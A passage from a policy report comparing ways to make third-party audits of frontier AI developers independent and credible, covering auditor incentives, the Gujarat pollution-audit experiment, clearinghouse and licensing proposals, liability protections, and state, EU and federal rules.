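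Accreditation also covers only a particular kind of work. BSI's accreditation is evidence that it can audit how a company manages AI, but not that it could tell whether a frontier model would break into a bank's computer systems. UKAS could not accredit anyone to make that judgement until somebody published criteria for it.

### When the developer picks and pays

A simple calculation shows how payment can influence an assessor. Let *V* be the value to the assessor of future work for a developer, and *d* the amount by which an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing that work. Let *L* be what the assessor would lose if it hid a fault and someone found out, and *r* the chance of that happening. On money alone, honesty pays only if:

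*rL* > *dV*

Suppose the next five years of a client's audits are worth $2.5 million to the assessor, and an unfavourable report makes losing the client 40 percentage points more likely. Reporting problems honestly then costs the assessor an expected $1 million. If being caught hiding them would cost it $10 million in damages and lost business, the assessor is better off reporting honestly only when the chance of being caught is above 10%.

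These figures are invented, and few assessors would be this calculating. The pressure is more likely to affect small decisions, such as whether to grade a fault as major or minor, or whether to insist on seeing one more system.

Results can be biased even if every auditor is honest. The careful auditor in the earlier example of 100 developers mistakenly passed 20% of those that did not comply. If a non-compliant developer can try three such auditors in turn and publish only a favourable result, its chance of a pass is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming the auditors err independently.

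NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) records the concern that auditors can become captured by the companies that hire them. One response is to define independence strictly. The VET AI Act, a U.S. Senate bill, defines a "nonaffiliated third party" as someone who, among other things, shares no ownership or corporate control with the developer and can demonstrate financial independence from it. A strict reading of the last condition would exclude an assessor that earns most of its income from one developer, and perhaps any assessor that the developer pays. The alternative is to have the developer pay for the audit but let someone else choose the auditor.

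### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers have tested that alternative on factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly placed about half of the plants in a new system and left the rest in the old one. The new system made four changes:

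- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- A separate technical team made back-checks, which means that it returned to some of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Even if every violation they reported was real, they passed 52 of every 59 plants that broke the rule. On that assumption, a favourable audit raised the probability that a plant complied from 41% to only about 44%.

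Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the old system's main fault was its incentives.

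The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without back-checks, or back-checks alone might have been enough. The regulator could also punish plants and even close them, so plants had a reason to clean up once the audits became accurate. An accurate report on a developer's compliance with a voluntary guideline would put much less pressure on the developer. In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state.

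### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published on 28 September, the day before the Accord, proposes applying most of this design to AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, under direct government oversight. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, including support for new auditing firms. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign an accredited firm.

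This would bring *d* in the calculation above close to zero, because a developer could not take future audits away from a firm that had criticised it. Developers would also find it harder to try several auditors and publish the best result.

The weakness is that participation is voluntary. A developer with something to hide could stay out, or leave after a harsh report and stop paying fees. The clearinghouse would have a milder version of the auditor's conflict of interest, since its budget would depend on keeping developers reasonably content. The conflict would be mildest if many developers contributed, but there are few frontier developers. If six contributed equally, losing one would cut the clearinghouse's fees by about 17%. A compulsory fee would solve this, but only Congress could impose one.

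Government oversight brings a different risk, which is political influence. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that partisan influence over them has grown. It therefore wants agencies to supervise private auditors rather than do all the testing themselves. But a federal clearinghouse would be open to the same influence. An administration in dispute with a developer could try to have an unusually hostile auditor assigned to that developer. Choosing the auditor by public lottery would make that difficult.

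Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a similar fund outside government. Developers would pool their money, and an independent non-profit would administer it with advice from industry and civil society. A separate administrator would reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors share costs. To qualify for money, assessors would need a record of red-teaming and strong internal security. They would choose from a list of approved methods that could change with the technology. As a precedent, the Meridian Institute ran the AI Safety Fund in a similar way. This version could start without legislation, but the developers could end it at any time.

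### The options Britain weighed

The British government's main concern was how customers could recognise a competent assessor. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimated that more than 524 companies in Britain sold AI assurance, a broad term for measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. Some people in the field already held certificates of competence, but the certificates were hard to judge for quality and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS. The tools also varied in quality, and the roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

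The department considered three ways to raise quality.

A professional body could certify or register individuals who have the right skills, as the UK Cyber Security Council does for security specialists. The department thought this option had the most near-term potential because demand was growing and it would help both customers and people seeking a career. But the department considered it too early for a regulated professional body, since nobody had settled what an AI assurance professional needs to know or how to separate the job from data science and cybersecurity.

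**Certifying processes.** A firm could obtain a quality mark for a particular procedure, such as its bias testing, so that customers would know what they were buying. But assessors often combine several procedures to suit each client, and best practice is still developing, so customers could wrongly infer from a mark that there is an agreed method. A firm that had paid to certify a method could also be discouraged from improving it. The department pointed to the Common Criteria, a scheme for security products, under which certification took six months to a year on average and cost more than many firms would pay.

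If UKAS accredited AI assurance firms, customers would have a mark that other countries recognise. But UKAS would need standards to assess the firms against, and AI assurance had few. The firms' services also varied so much that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all.

The department chose to develop the profession first. It announced a consortium that would start with a framework of the skills assessors need, and it set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. It expected process certification and accreditation to become more useful as the market matured. UKAS was already running its pilot for ISO/IEC 42001.

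This order makes sense for a market of mostly ordinary AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. It is less useful for the Accord, because a professional register would stop a developer from presenting an unqualified auditor as an expert, but the developer could still choose the most accommodating auditor on the register.

### Direct licensing

Under direct licensing, a government agency decides who may assess AI developers and can revoke that permission. Similarly, American accounting firms that audit public companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their work and can bar them from doing these audits. The notified bodies under the EU's AI Act are another example, and California's new legislation also provides for the state to designate assessors.

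Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent evaluators, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (2026) that the AI developer Anthropic calls for them in its Advanced AI Framework. The framework
 proposes that evaluators be qualified and supported by standards, licensing and pooled funding, with safeguards against shopping around for an evaluator. In Europe, the think tank interface has proposed that the European Commission's AI Office run an accreditation scheme for evaluators of general-purpose models. It argues that car makers are large enough to demand certificates from their suppliers, but small European firms have to accept whatever terms an AI developer offers. The AI Office has held a workshop on the subject, and the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the report.

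Losing a licence is a stronger sanction than losing a voluntary accreditation, because an assessor without a licence has to stop work. The licensing agency could also demand to see an assessor's files after an incident. But it would need experts who could recognise a bad assessment, and they are scarce. Strict entry rules would protect the first licensed firms from competition. If the agency came under political pressure, it could remove an assessor whose findings it disliked.

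The arrangements differ most in who chooses the assessor and whose money pays for the work.

| Arrangement | Who approves assessors | Who chooses one | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Nobody | The developer | The developer |
| ISO/IEC 42001 ladder | An accreditation body | The developer | The developer |
| British roadmap | In time, a professional body | The developer or other client | The developer or other client |
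| Direct licensing | A government agency | The developer, unless the law provides otherwise | The developer, unless the law provides otherwise |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | A fund, from developers' fees |

The ladder, the roadmap and licensing mainly address competence. Of the five, only the clearinghouse necessarily changes the two conditions that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. It could be combined with any of the others, for example by drawing names from a list of licensed firms.

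### When only a few firms can do the work

Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random easily. But only a handful of organisations have examined a frontier AI developer from the inside, and some of them employ only a few people who could do it again.

A central fund does not depend on the number of assessors. The flat fee is harder to copy because an audit of a frontier developer has no standard size. Brundage and colleagues also expect the cost to rise steeply with the level of assurance. An assessor on a flat fee keeps whatever it does not spend, so it has a reason to stop early. A fund could set one fee for each level of assurance and approve extra payments when the assessor finds something that needs more work.

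Random assignment would still help with as few as three assessors. A developer could not reward a lenient firm with next year's contract, because a draw would decide who got it. But conflicts of interest would shrink the pool. If one firm had advised the developer and another had recently hired the developer's head of security, only the third would be eligible. The fund would also find it hard to expel a poor assessor if that left two firms to examine every developer. It would therefore need to spend some of its money on training new assessors.

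Back-checks require a second competent team, but it only has to repeat part of the work. Suppose an assessor reports 50 findings and a second team repeats ten of them, chosen at random. If five of the 50 are false, the second team has about a 69% chance of picking at least one false finding. If only one is false, the chance is 20%. Back-checks therefore catch habitual carelessness or dishonesty much better than a single lapse. Annual back-checks deter assessors more than these figures suggest, because the chance of catching one that keeps reporting false findings grows each year.

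In Gujarat, the second team could put an instrument in the same chimney, but checking an AI audit would require the developer to preserve the exact version of the model, the test environment and the logs. Some findings would be easy to repeat, such as whether an access list existed on a certain date, but others depend on judgement, and two teams trained in the same methods could overlook the same danger. Paying assessors for agreeing with the second team, as the researchers did in the second year, could make this worse if assessors learned to report what they expected that team to find.

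A government laboratory could supply that second team. NTIA recommended that the federal government build its own capacity to evaluate AI and act as a backstop for independent auditors. Repeating a tenth or a fifth of the work would take far fewer experts than doing all of it.

### The Center for Democracy and Technology's tests

An independent assessor can still do a useless assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit in Washington, supports outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could make things worse. In CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva describe three ways this could happen. Assessors could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk, they could neglect the harms that affect people most, or the system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

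A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so a missing audit did not prove a violation. Auditors' independence could make little difference where no audit took place.

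A good system would therefore have to cover the main risks, attend to the people affected and put their protection first. The clearinghouse would better meet the first condition if it also set the scope of each audit, because the developer could no longer steer the assessor away from its riskiest models. The proposals to register, accredit or license assessors leave the scope to the contract unless a rule is added to govern it. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and none of the proposals solves that technical problem.

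The British roadmap does best on the second condition. Research done for it with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that auditors must be able to evaluate AI's wider effects on society as well as technical compliance. If a clearinghouse's assessors all specialised in cyberattacks and biological weapons, they might never check whether a model gives worse medical advice to some patients. The clearinghouse could avoid this by accrediting several kinds of specialist and assigning them as a team.

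The third condition is the hardest to meet, because each of these schemes would give developers something to show customers, regulators and courts, whether or not it made anyone safer. Bogen has since argued that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe, and Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that she wants audits that can change what companies do. CDT (2025) observed that assessment against defined standards can lead to specific actions, such as compulsory repairs or keeping a product off the market. Licensing comes closest to this, since an agency that licenses assessors might also act on their reports. A clearinghouse would need at least the power to publish results, because otherwise its independent auditors' reports would go only to board committees, as under the Accord.

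### Too few assessors

All of these proposals assume that qualified people exist. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires outside audits of large frontier developers. A column reprinted in Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the audits begin in 2028, which leaves about a year to create that profession.

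The profession already exists in a loose form. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 12,500 people worked in AI assurance in Britain, though third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), written with CDT, describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that the work varies enormously between providers. Someone who checks a bank's lending model for bias has useful skills, but may never have tested a system that monitors thousands of AI agents by attacking it.

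British firms told the department that they struggled to find staff who knew machine learning as well as law, governance and standards. They mostly trained auditors themselves, because courses were expensive and had little practical use. An audit team can divide the work, with technical specialists testing the models and governance specialists interviewing managers, so nobody needs every skill. But someone still has to understand both kinds of work well enough to notice when the technical results contradict what the managers said.

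NTIA suggested that the government could pay for education and research, offer prizes, and supply data and computing power, but these measures would take years to produce experienced assessors. The quickest source of assessors is the developers' own staff, who already know how frontier models work.

### Staff who move between developers and assessors

Former employees of a developer know where to look for faults, but they may also have friends there, own its shares or hope to return. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, known as AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions would let a badly compromised evaluation pass as independent.

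Bak-Coleman imagines a brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with a grant from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1's check on employment does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and that its rules also allow an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

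The story shows what the rules might permit, not that any real evaluator has softened a report, and an evaluator can be stricter than AEF-1 requires. Still, several of the loopholes would be easy to close. Assessors could declare jobs, consulting work and shareholdings from the past two years, and report any job offer as soon as it arrives. Donors could also declare their stakes.

American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company for a year if the company's chief executive or finance chief has just come from the firm's audit team. The same waiting period in AI might backfire. With only three assessors in the draw, a developer could remove the strictest one by hiring its lead investigator. Barring the developer from hiring anyone who had assessed it in the past year would be safer, but assessors would then find it harder to recruit people who may later want to work for a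 developer.

### Protection for unfavourable findings

An assessor's independence matters most when it finds something the developer does not want to hear. In Desai's example, an evaluator discovers a serious security flaw in a frontier model, and the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope. The evaluator must then be able to stand by its evidence.

The contract can provide some of the protection. In it, the developer can agree to pay regardless of the result, not to end the audit because of a finding, and to let the assessor publish its conclusions. A central fund could make these terms a condition of taking part, so that no assessor would have to bargain for them alone.

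Contracts do not remove an assessor's fear of losing access next time. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, but it could do the work only because OpenAI had invited it in. Bak-Coleman considers future access a form of leverage that AEF-1 cannot address. The pressure is stronger for some assessors than for others. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that the organisation did not depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood has other research to do. A firm that depends on audits for its income would have more to lose, and a clearinghouse would protect it because the developer could not refuse the next assessor without leaving the scheme.

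The law could protect assessors from being sued over honest criticism. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop that discussed legal protection for outside evaluators, modeled on protections in software security. Many software companies promise not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly.

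Complete immunity would go too far, since it would also cover an assessor that issued a pass without doing the tests. NTIA noted that independent evaluation may depend both on exposure to liability, perhaps for auditors, and on protection from it. A law could protect an assessor's documented, good-faith findings while leaving it liable for negligent passes. At present, a harsh report tends to carry more legal risk for the assessor than a lenient one. A developer has a contract with the assessor and can threaten to sue over a harsh report, but a stranger whose systems the model later breaks into has no such contract and would find it much harder to sue over a lenient one.

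## Why a developer would seek a certificate

A voluntary scheme can examine only the developers that apply. A developer that already follows the guideline will probably pass, so it risks little more than the fee. One that doesn't would have to change its practices or expect to fail, and it can avoid both by not applying.

Suppose an assessment costs $500,000 and a certificate brings in $1 million of extra business. The careful auditor in the earlier example passed 90% of compliant developers and 20% of non-compliant ones. On average, a compliant developer gains $400,000 by applying and a non-compliant one loses $300,000. If only compliant developers apply, customers can trust the certificates, but assessors never examine the companies that most need checking.

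A bigger reward would attract more developers, though not always improved ones. Say the non-compliant developer could put its practices right for $2 million. It can reform and then apply, or apply as it is and hope for a mistaken pass. Let *V* be the value of the certificate, *K* the cost of reform, and *a* and *b*, as before, the chances that a compliant and a non-compliant developer pass. Reform is the better choice only if:

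(*a* − *b*)*V* > *K*

This requires a reward of more than about $2.9 million with the careful auditor, and more than $10 million with the lax one, which passes 70% of non-compliant developers. For any reward between about $700,000 and $10 million, the developer would do best to apply to the lax auditor without changing anything. These figures are invented, but they show why a large reward makes lax auditing more harmful. The same reasoning may help explain why the more polluting firms in the American chemical industry tended to join a voluntary programme that had no outside checks.

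### Customers and public purchasing

Customers could reward certification by refusing to buy from uncertified developers. Business customers may already have some influence, since Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft obtained their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for services that other companies buy. But customers ask about the products they use, so their demand might never lead an assessor to examine unreleased models in test environments, where Anthropic's four incidents began.

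Customers also need a certified alternative. If only three developers can supply the model a hospital group wants, and none is certified, the group must drop its demand for a certificate or do without the model.

Governments are in a stronger position because they buy a great deal and can set conditions that protect other people. For example, an American cloud company generally needs authorisation under FedRAMP to hold federal agencies' data. In this federal programme, accredited outside assessors examine the company's security. A similar rule for AI would require developers to have a certificate to enter a large market.

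A rule that government agencies buy only certified models could still fail to make AI development safer in general. A developer might build a separate version of its model for the government and have only that version certified. The expense of certification could keep out smaller suppliers, and an agency that badly wanted an uncertified model might grant an exception. A government that wanted safer development in general would have to ask about the whole company, including the models it does not sell.

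### Insurance

Insurers must pay when an AI agent they cover causes a loss, so they have reason to require a certificate before offering cover, or to charge certified developers less. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for agents, was founded to combine certification with insurance. Demand for such cover may grow as ordinary business policies exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

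However, the saving on premiums may be too small to pay for a serious audit. If an insurer puts the chance of a full claim on a $50 million policy at 1% a year, its expected cost is $500,000. Certification that halved the risk would let the insurer cut the premium by about $250,000, which is less than the lowest estimate by Brundage and colleagues for an AAL-1 audit of a frontier developer. The saving is more likely to cover the cost for a small firm that sells one agent and needs a cheaper certificate.

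Insurers also have little to base a discount on. A car insurer can compare millions of drivers and their accidents, but nobody has a similar record of losses from certified and uncertified AI systems. Until there is one, a discount may reflect competition for customers more than any difference in risk.

Because of the policy limit, the insurer has good reason to prevent frequent, moderate losses, such as leaked customer data, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe. If a model caused $1 billion of damage, the insurer in this example would pay for only 5% of it. Liability insurance also covers only harm for which the developer is legally responsible, so its effect depends on what the courts decide.

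### Protection in lawsuits

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a clinic's computers and deletes its records, and the clinic sues the developer for negligence. The clinic has found an email in which an engineer warned that the agent's barriers did not work. The developer has a certificate that covers this kind of break-in. The certificate's value depends on which of three rules the court applies.

Under a full defence, often called a safe harbour, the developer wins by showing that it had a valid certificate, and the email makes no difference. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes something close to this. Private bodies would hold developers to a higher standard of care, and developers that opted in would be protected from liability when customers misused their models.

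Under a presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes that the developer was careful, but the clinic can use the email to prove otherwise. The presumption helps the developer less than it might seem to, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. It helps most if the law also requires stronger proof than usual, or lets a judge dismiss the case before the clinic can search the developer's files.

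If the certificate is merely admissible as evidence, the jury hears about both it and the email and decides how much weight to give each. Courts often admit such evidence without a special law, so this rule gives developers little extra reason to apply. The rule may deter some developers, since a critical audit report could help the clinic. California's legislators replaced a legal defence with a weaker rule as they revised their bill.

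Legal protection is worth most to the developers most likely to face lawsuits, so it could attract companies that would not seek a certificate because of customer demand alone. That also makes it dangerous if the assessor is lax, because the riskiest developers would gain the most from an undeserved pass.

Critics object that legal protection would reward developers for holding a certificate rather than for acting carefully. In the clinic's case, a full defence would shift the loss from a careless developer to its victim because of an assessor's mistake. Anthropic (2026), a likely beneficiary of such protection, agrees. It argues in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments, that complying with a federal regime should not in itself bring immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability.

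Supporters can reply that a presumption is open to rebuttal and that an assessor can withdraw the certificate. This reply is stronger against the objection to a full defence than against the objection to a presumption. The evidence needed to rebut a presumption is mostly in the developer's files, and a small clinic may not be able to afford to search for it. Withdrawal also takes time. If a barrier fails in March and the assessor withdraws the certificate in June, a clinic that suffers a break-in in April still faces the presumption. Courts could prevent this by protecting only developers that met the criteria on the day of the injury, but then the parties would have to argue about the developer's conduct, and the certificate would save the developer little.

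### Regulatory markets

A government can also require developers to choose an assessor. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes such a system. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which the system would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark start from two weaknesses in existing approaches. Governments lack the expertise to write detailed technical rules for AI and keep them current, which they call a technical deficit. Governments therefore leave the details to standards organisations such as ISO, whose committees consist largely of industry experts. That creates a democratic deficit, because AI standards involve political choices. When engineers wrote safety standards for steam boilers in the 1830s, everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what counts as discrimination by a hiring tool.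 The public also can't easily follow the committees' decisions. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 ISO standards on AI, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

Their system would work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. These can be numerical, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or principles, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
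2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for licences and show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Each developer or other regulated firm must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which sets detailed requirements, monitors the firm and penalises violations.
4. The government audits the private regulators against the outcomes and sets the rules under which they compete.

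A private regulator for banks might build software that continually samples transactions and checks how a bank's AI handles them. Hadfield and Clark hope competition would encourage investment in such tools, which they think governments are unlikely to build. A private regulator could also seek licences in several countries and adapt its service to each.

Firms might choose the most lenient regulator. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, responds that every private regulator would have to achieve the outcomes set by the government, and could compete only by doing so more cheaply or conveniently.

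That answer depends on whether the government can measure the outcomes. It can count fraudulent transactions, so it would soon notice a regulator whose banks had too many. Catastrophes are too rare to judge a regulator this way. Suppose a private regulator oversees six frontier developers for five years without a disaster. By the same calculation used for clean test trials, those 30 developer-years rule out only an annual disaster rate above about 10% per developer, and 10% would be appalling. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which would take much of the expertise that the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

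### The Minnesota bill

Fathom, the non-profit that campaigns for independent evaluators, has promoted a voluntary version of this idea to state legislators. In this version, the private regulators are independent verification organisations (IVOs), private or non-profit assessors that a government designates to check AI systems. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) sets out how IVOs would operate.

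An applicant for an IVO licence would file a plan with the state's commissioner of commerce. The plan would list the risks the IVO intended to check, define an acceptable level for each, and set measurable targets, test methods and grounds for withdrawing verification. The commissioner could license the IVO for some or all of these risks. The IVO could later change its methods with immediate effect, but the commissioner would have six months to reject the change.

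Developers would not have to use an IVO, so the bill offers them an incentive. A developer sued over an injury or property damage would get a rebuttable presumption against liability if three conditions were met. A licensed IVO must have verified the system at the time of the injury, the injury must have come from a risk that the IVO was licensed to check and had checked, and the system must belong to the part of the market that the licence covers. For example, if an IVO had verified a chatbot only against cyberattacks, the developer would not get this presumption when the chatbot's medical advice harmed a patient.

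A presumption against liability is broader than a presumption of reasonable care, because it could also apply to product-liability claims that do not depend on carelessness. The bill does not specify how much evidence would overturn the presumption, so courts would have to decide.

The bill also gives the public a weaker role than Hadfield and Clark's model, in which the government sets the outcomes first. Under the bill, each IVO would propose its own definition of acceptable risk, and the commissioner would decide whether the plan was adequate. Two IVOs could win approval for different definitions of the same risk, and a developer could pick the IVO whose definition was easier to meet.

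A strict licensing rule partly makes up for this. The commissioner must revoke an IVO's licence if a system it verified causes material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, but may first let the IVO correct the problem. This gives the IVO a strong reason to be careful, perhaps too strong. Read literally, the rule could close an IVO over one failure among hundreds of verified systems, and its other clients would then lose their protection against claims for later injuries. To avoid that, IVOs might turn away risky developers, the ones the inducement should attract.

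Minnesota has not adopted the bill. The Senate referred it to a committee on 23 March 2026, and track.mn's *SF4636* (2026), a legislative tracking page, lists no later action. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Commerce Finance and Policy Committee Minutes* (2026) record that the House version had a hearing on 7 April, where a representative of Fathom was the only witness, and that the committee then set it aside. The legislature's two-year cycle of regular sessions ended in May, so supporters would have to introduce the bill again.

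### The EU's code of practice

The European Union combines a voluntary code with compulsory duties. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has three chapters describing how to meet these duties, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

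A company that signs the code has the same legal duties as before, but it can point to the code to show how it meets them. The European Commission then concentrates on checking whether the company does what the code requires. A company that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets fines, which it has had the power to impose since August 2026.

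Signing the code brings a weaker legal benefit than following harmonised standards, because it creates no presumption that a provider meets the legal requirements. The benefit has still been enough to persuade most of the leading American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Commission's AI Office monitors whether signatories follow the code, and no outside auditor has to confirm it. The safety chapter requires independent evaluators to test models that pose systemic risks, but they assess the model, not the company's compliance. A signatory can go without them if its model is at least as safe as a suitable comparison model, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a company that searched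 half-heartedly could also benefit from it.

The EU's approach therefore makes signing attractive but creates little demand for certificates. Its advantage over a purely voluntary pledge is that the duties in the Act still apply to companies that refuse to sign.

### From inducement to duty

American legislators have begun to require outside checks directly. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the frontier AI laws in California and New York generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. New York's legislature first included an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its audit requirement, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on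 6 July 2026.

The table compares the Illinois law with a federal draft bill and Anthropic's proposed framework, both from June 2026. The operation counts measure the computing used to train a model.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Discussion draft | A company's proposal |
| Who is covered | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations | The same thresholds | Developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations, with AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
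| When checks happen | Yearly from 2028 | Within a year of enactment, then every six months | Within six months of enactment, then regularly |
| What the assessor checks | Whether the developer follows the law and its own safety framework | The same, and whether its safeguards are adequate | Whether the developer's risk assessment is sound |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted audit report | Combined findings from many audits | The evaluator's own review |

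Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Each year, an independent auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

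The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and employ or contract with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can replace one it finds too strict.

Like an audit under the Accord, this audit does not assess whether the developer's framework is good enough, so a developer that makes modest promises could get a better report than one that makes ambitious ones. The law requires the framework to cover subjects such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the internal use of models, but this does not stop a developer from setting low standards for them. A developer that materially weakens its framework must also publish the new version with a justification.

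The penalties give developers only a modest reason to comply. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit could cost $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping a first audit might be no more than the price of a thorough one. Damage to the developer's reputation would probably matter more. The same penalties apply to materially false statements about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An honest auditor's report would make such false statements much easier to detect.

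OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026). A company that expects to pay for audits anyway has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for them too, but a voluntary scheme cannot make them do so.

Illinois may accept compliance with federal rules instead, if those rules include equivalent requirements for independent audits and incident reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a future federal framework could qualify. The Accord would not qualify on its present terms, because its four layers include no duty to report incidents to the government.

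Virginia has taken a smaller step. A new law there directs a state commission to recommend how to license outside auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It had no bill number, and the California committee still called it a discussion draft in its analysis for a 1 July hearing.

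The draft makes IVOs compulsory for large frontier developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, would license them and could revoke their licences. An IVO would have access to a developer's staff and systems as well as its documents. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to tell the government. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued.

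The IVO would also have to judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, which the Illinois auditor does not. The draft defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing a million deaths has an expected loss of 10,000 lives. It might still pass if its developer could persuade the IVO that it would probably save 20,000 lives through new medicines. Many people would reject that trade-off, particularly if they bore the risk and others received the medicines. Hadfield and Clark want governments to make this kind of political choice.

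The public would have little opportunity to object, because reports on individual developers would go to the government and be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The government would publish only redacted, combined findings, so a customer could not learn how a particular company had done.

Victims would also find it very hard to sue a careless IVO. The draft makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An assessor that hid a fault would therefore risk little more than its licence and reputation if someone found out. This would greatly reduce *L*, the loss from being discovered in the earlier calculation of whether honesty benefits an assessor.

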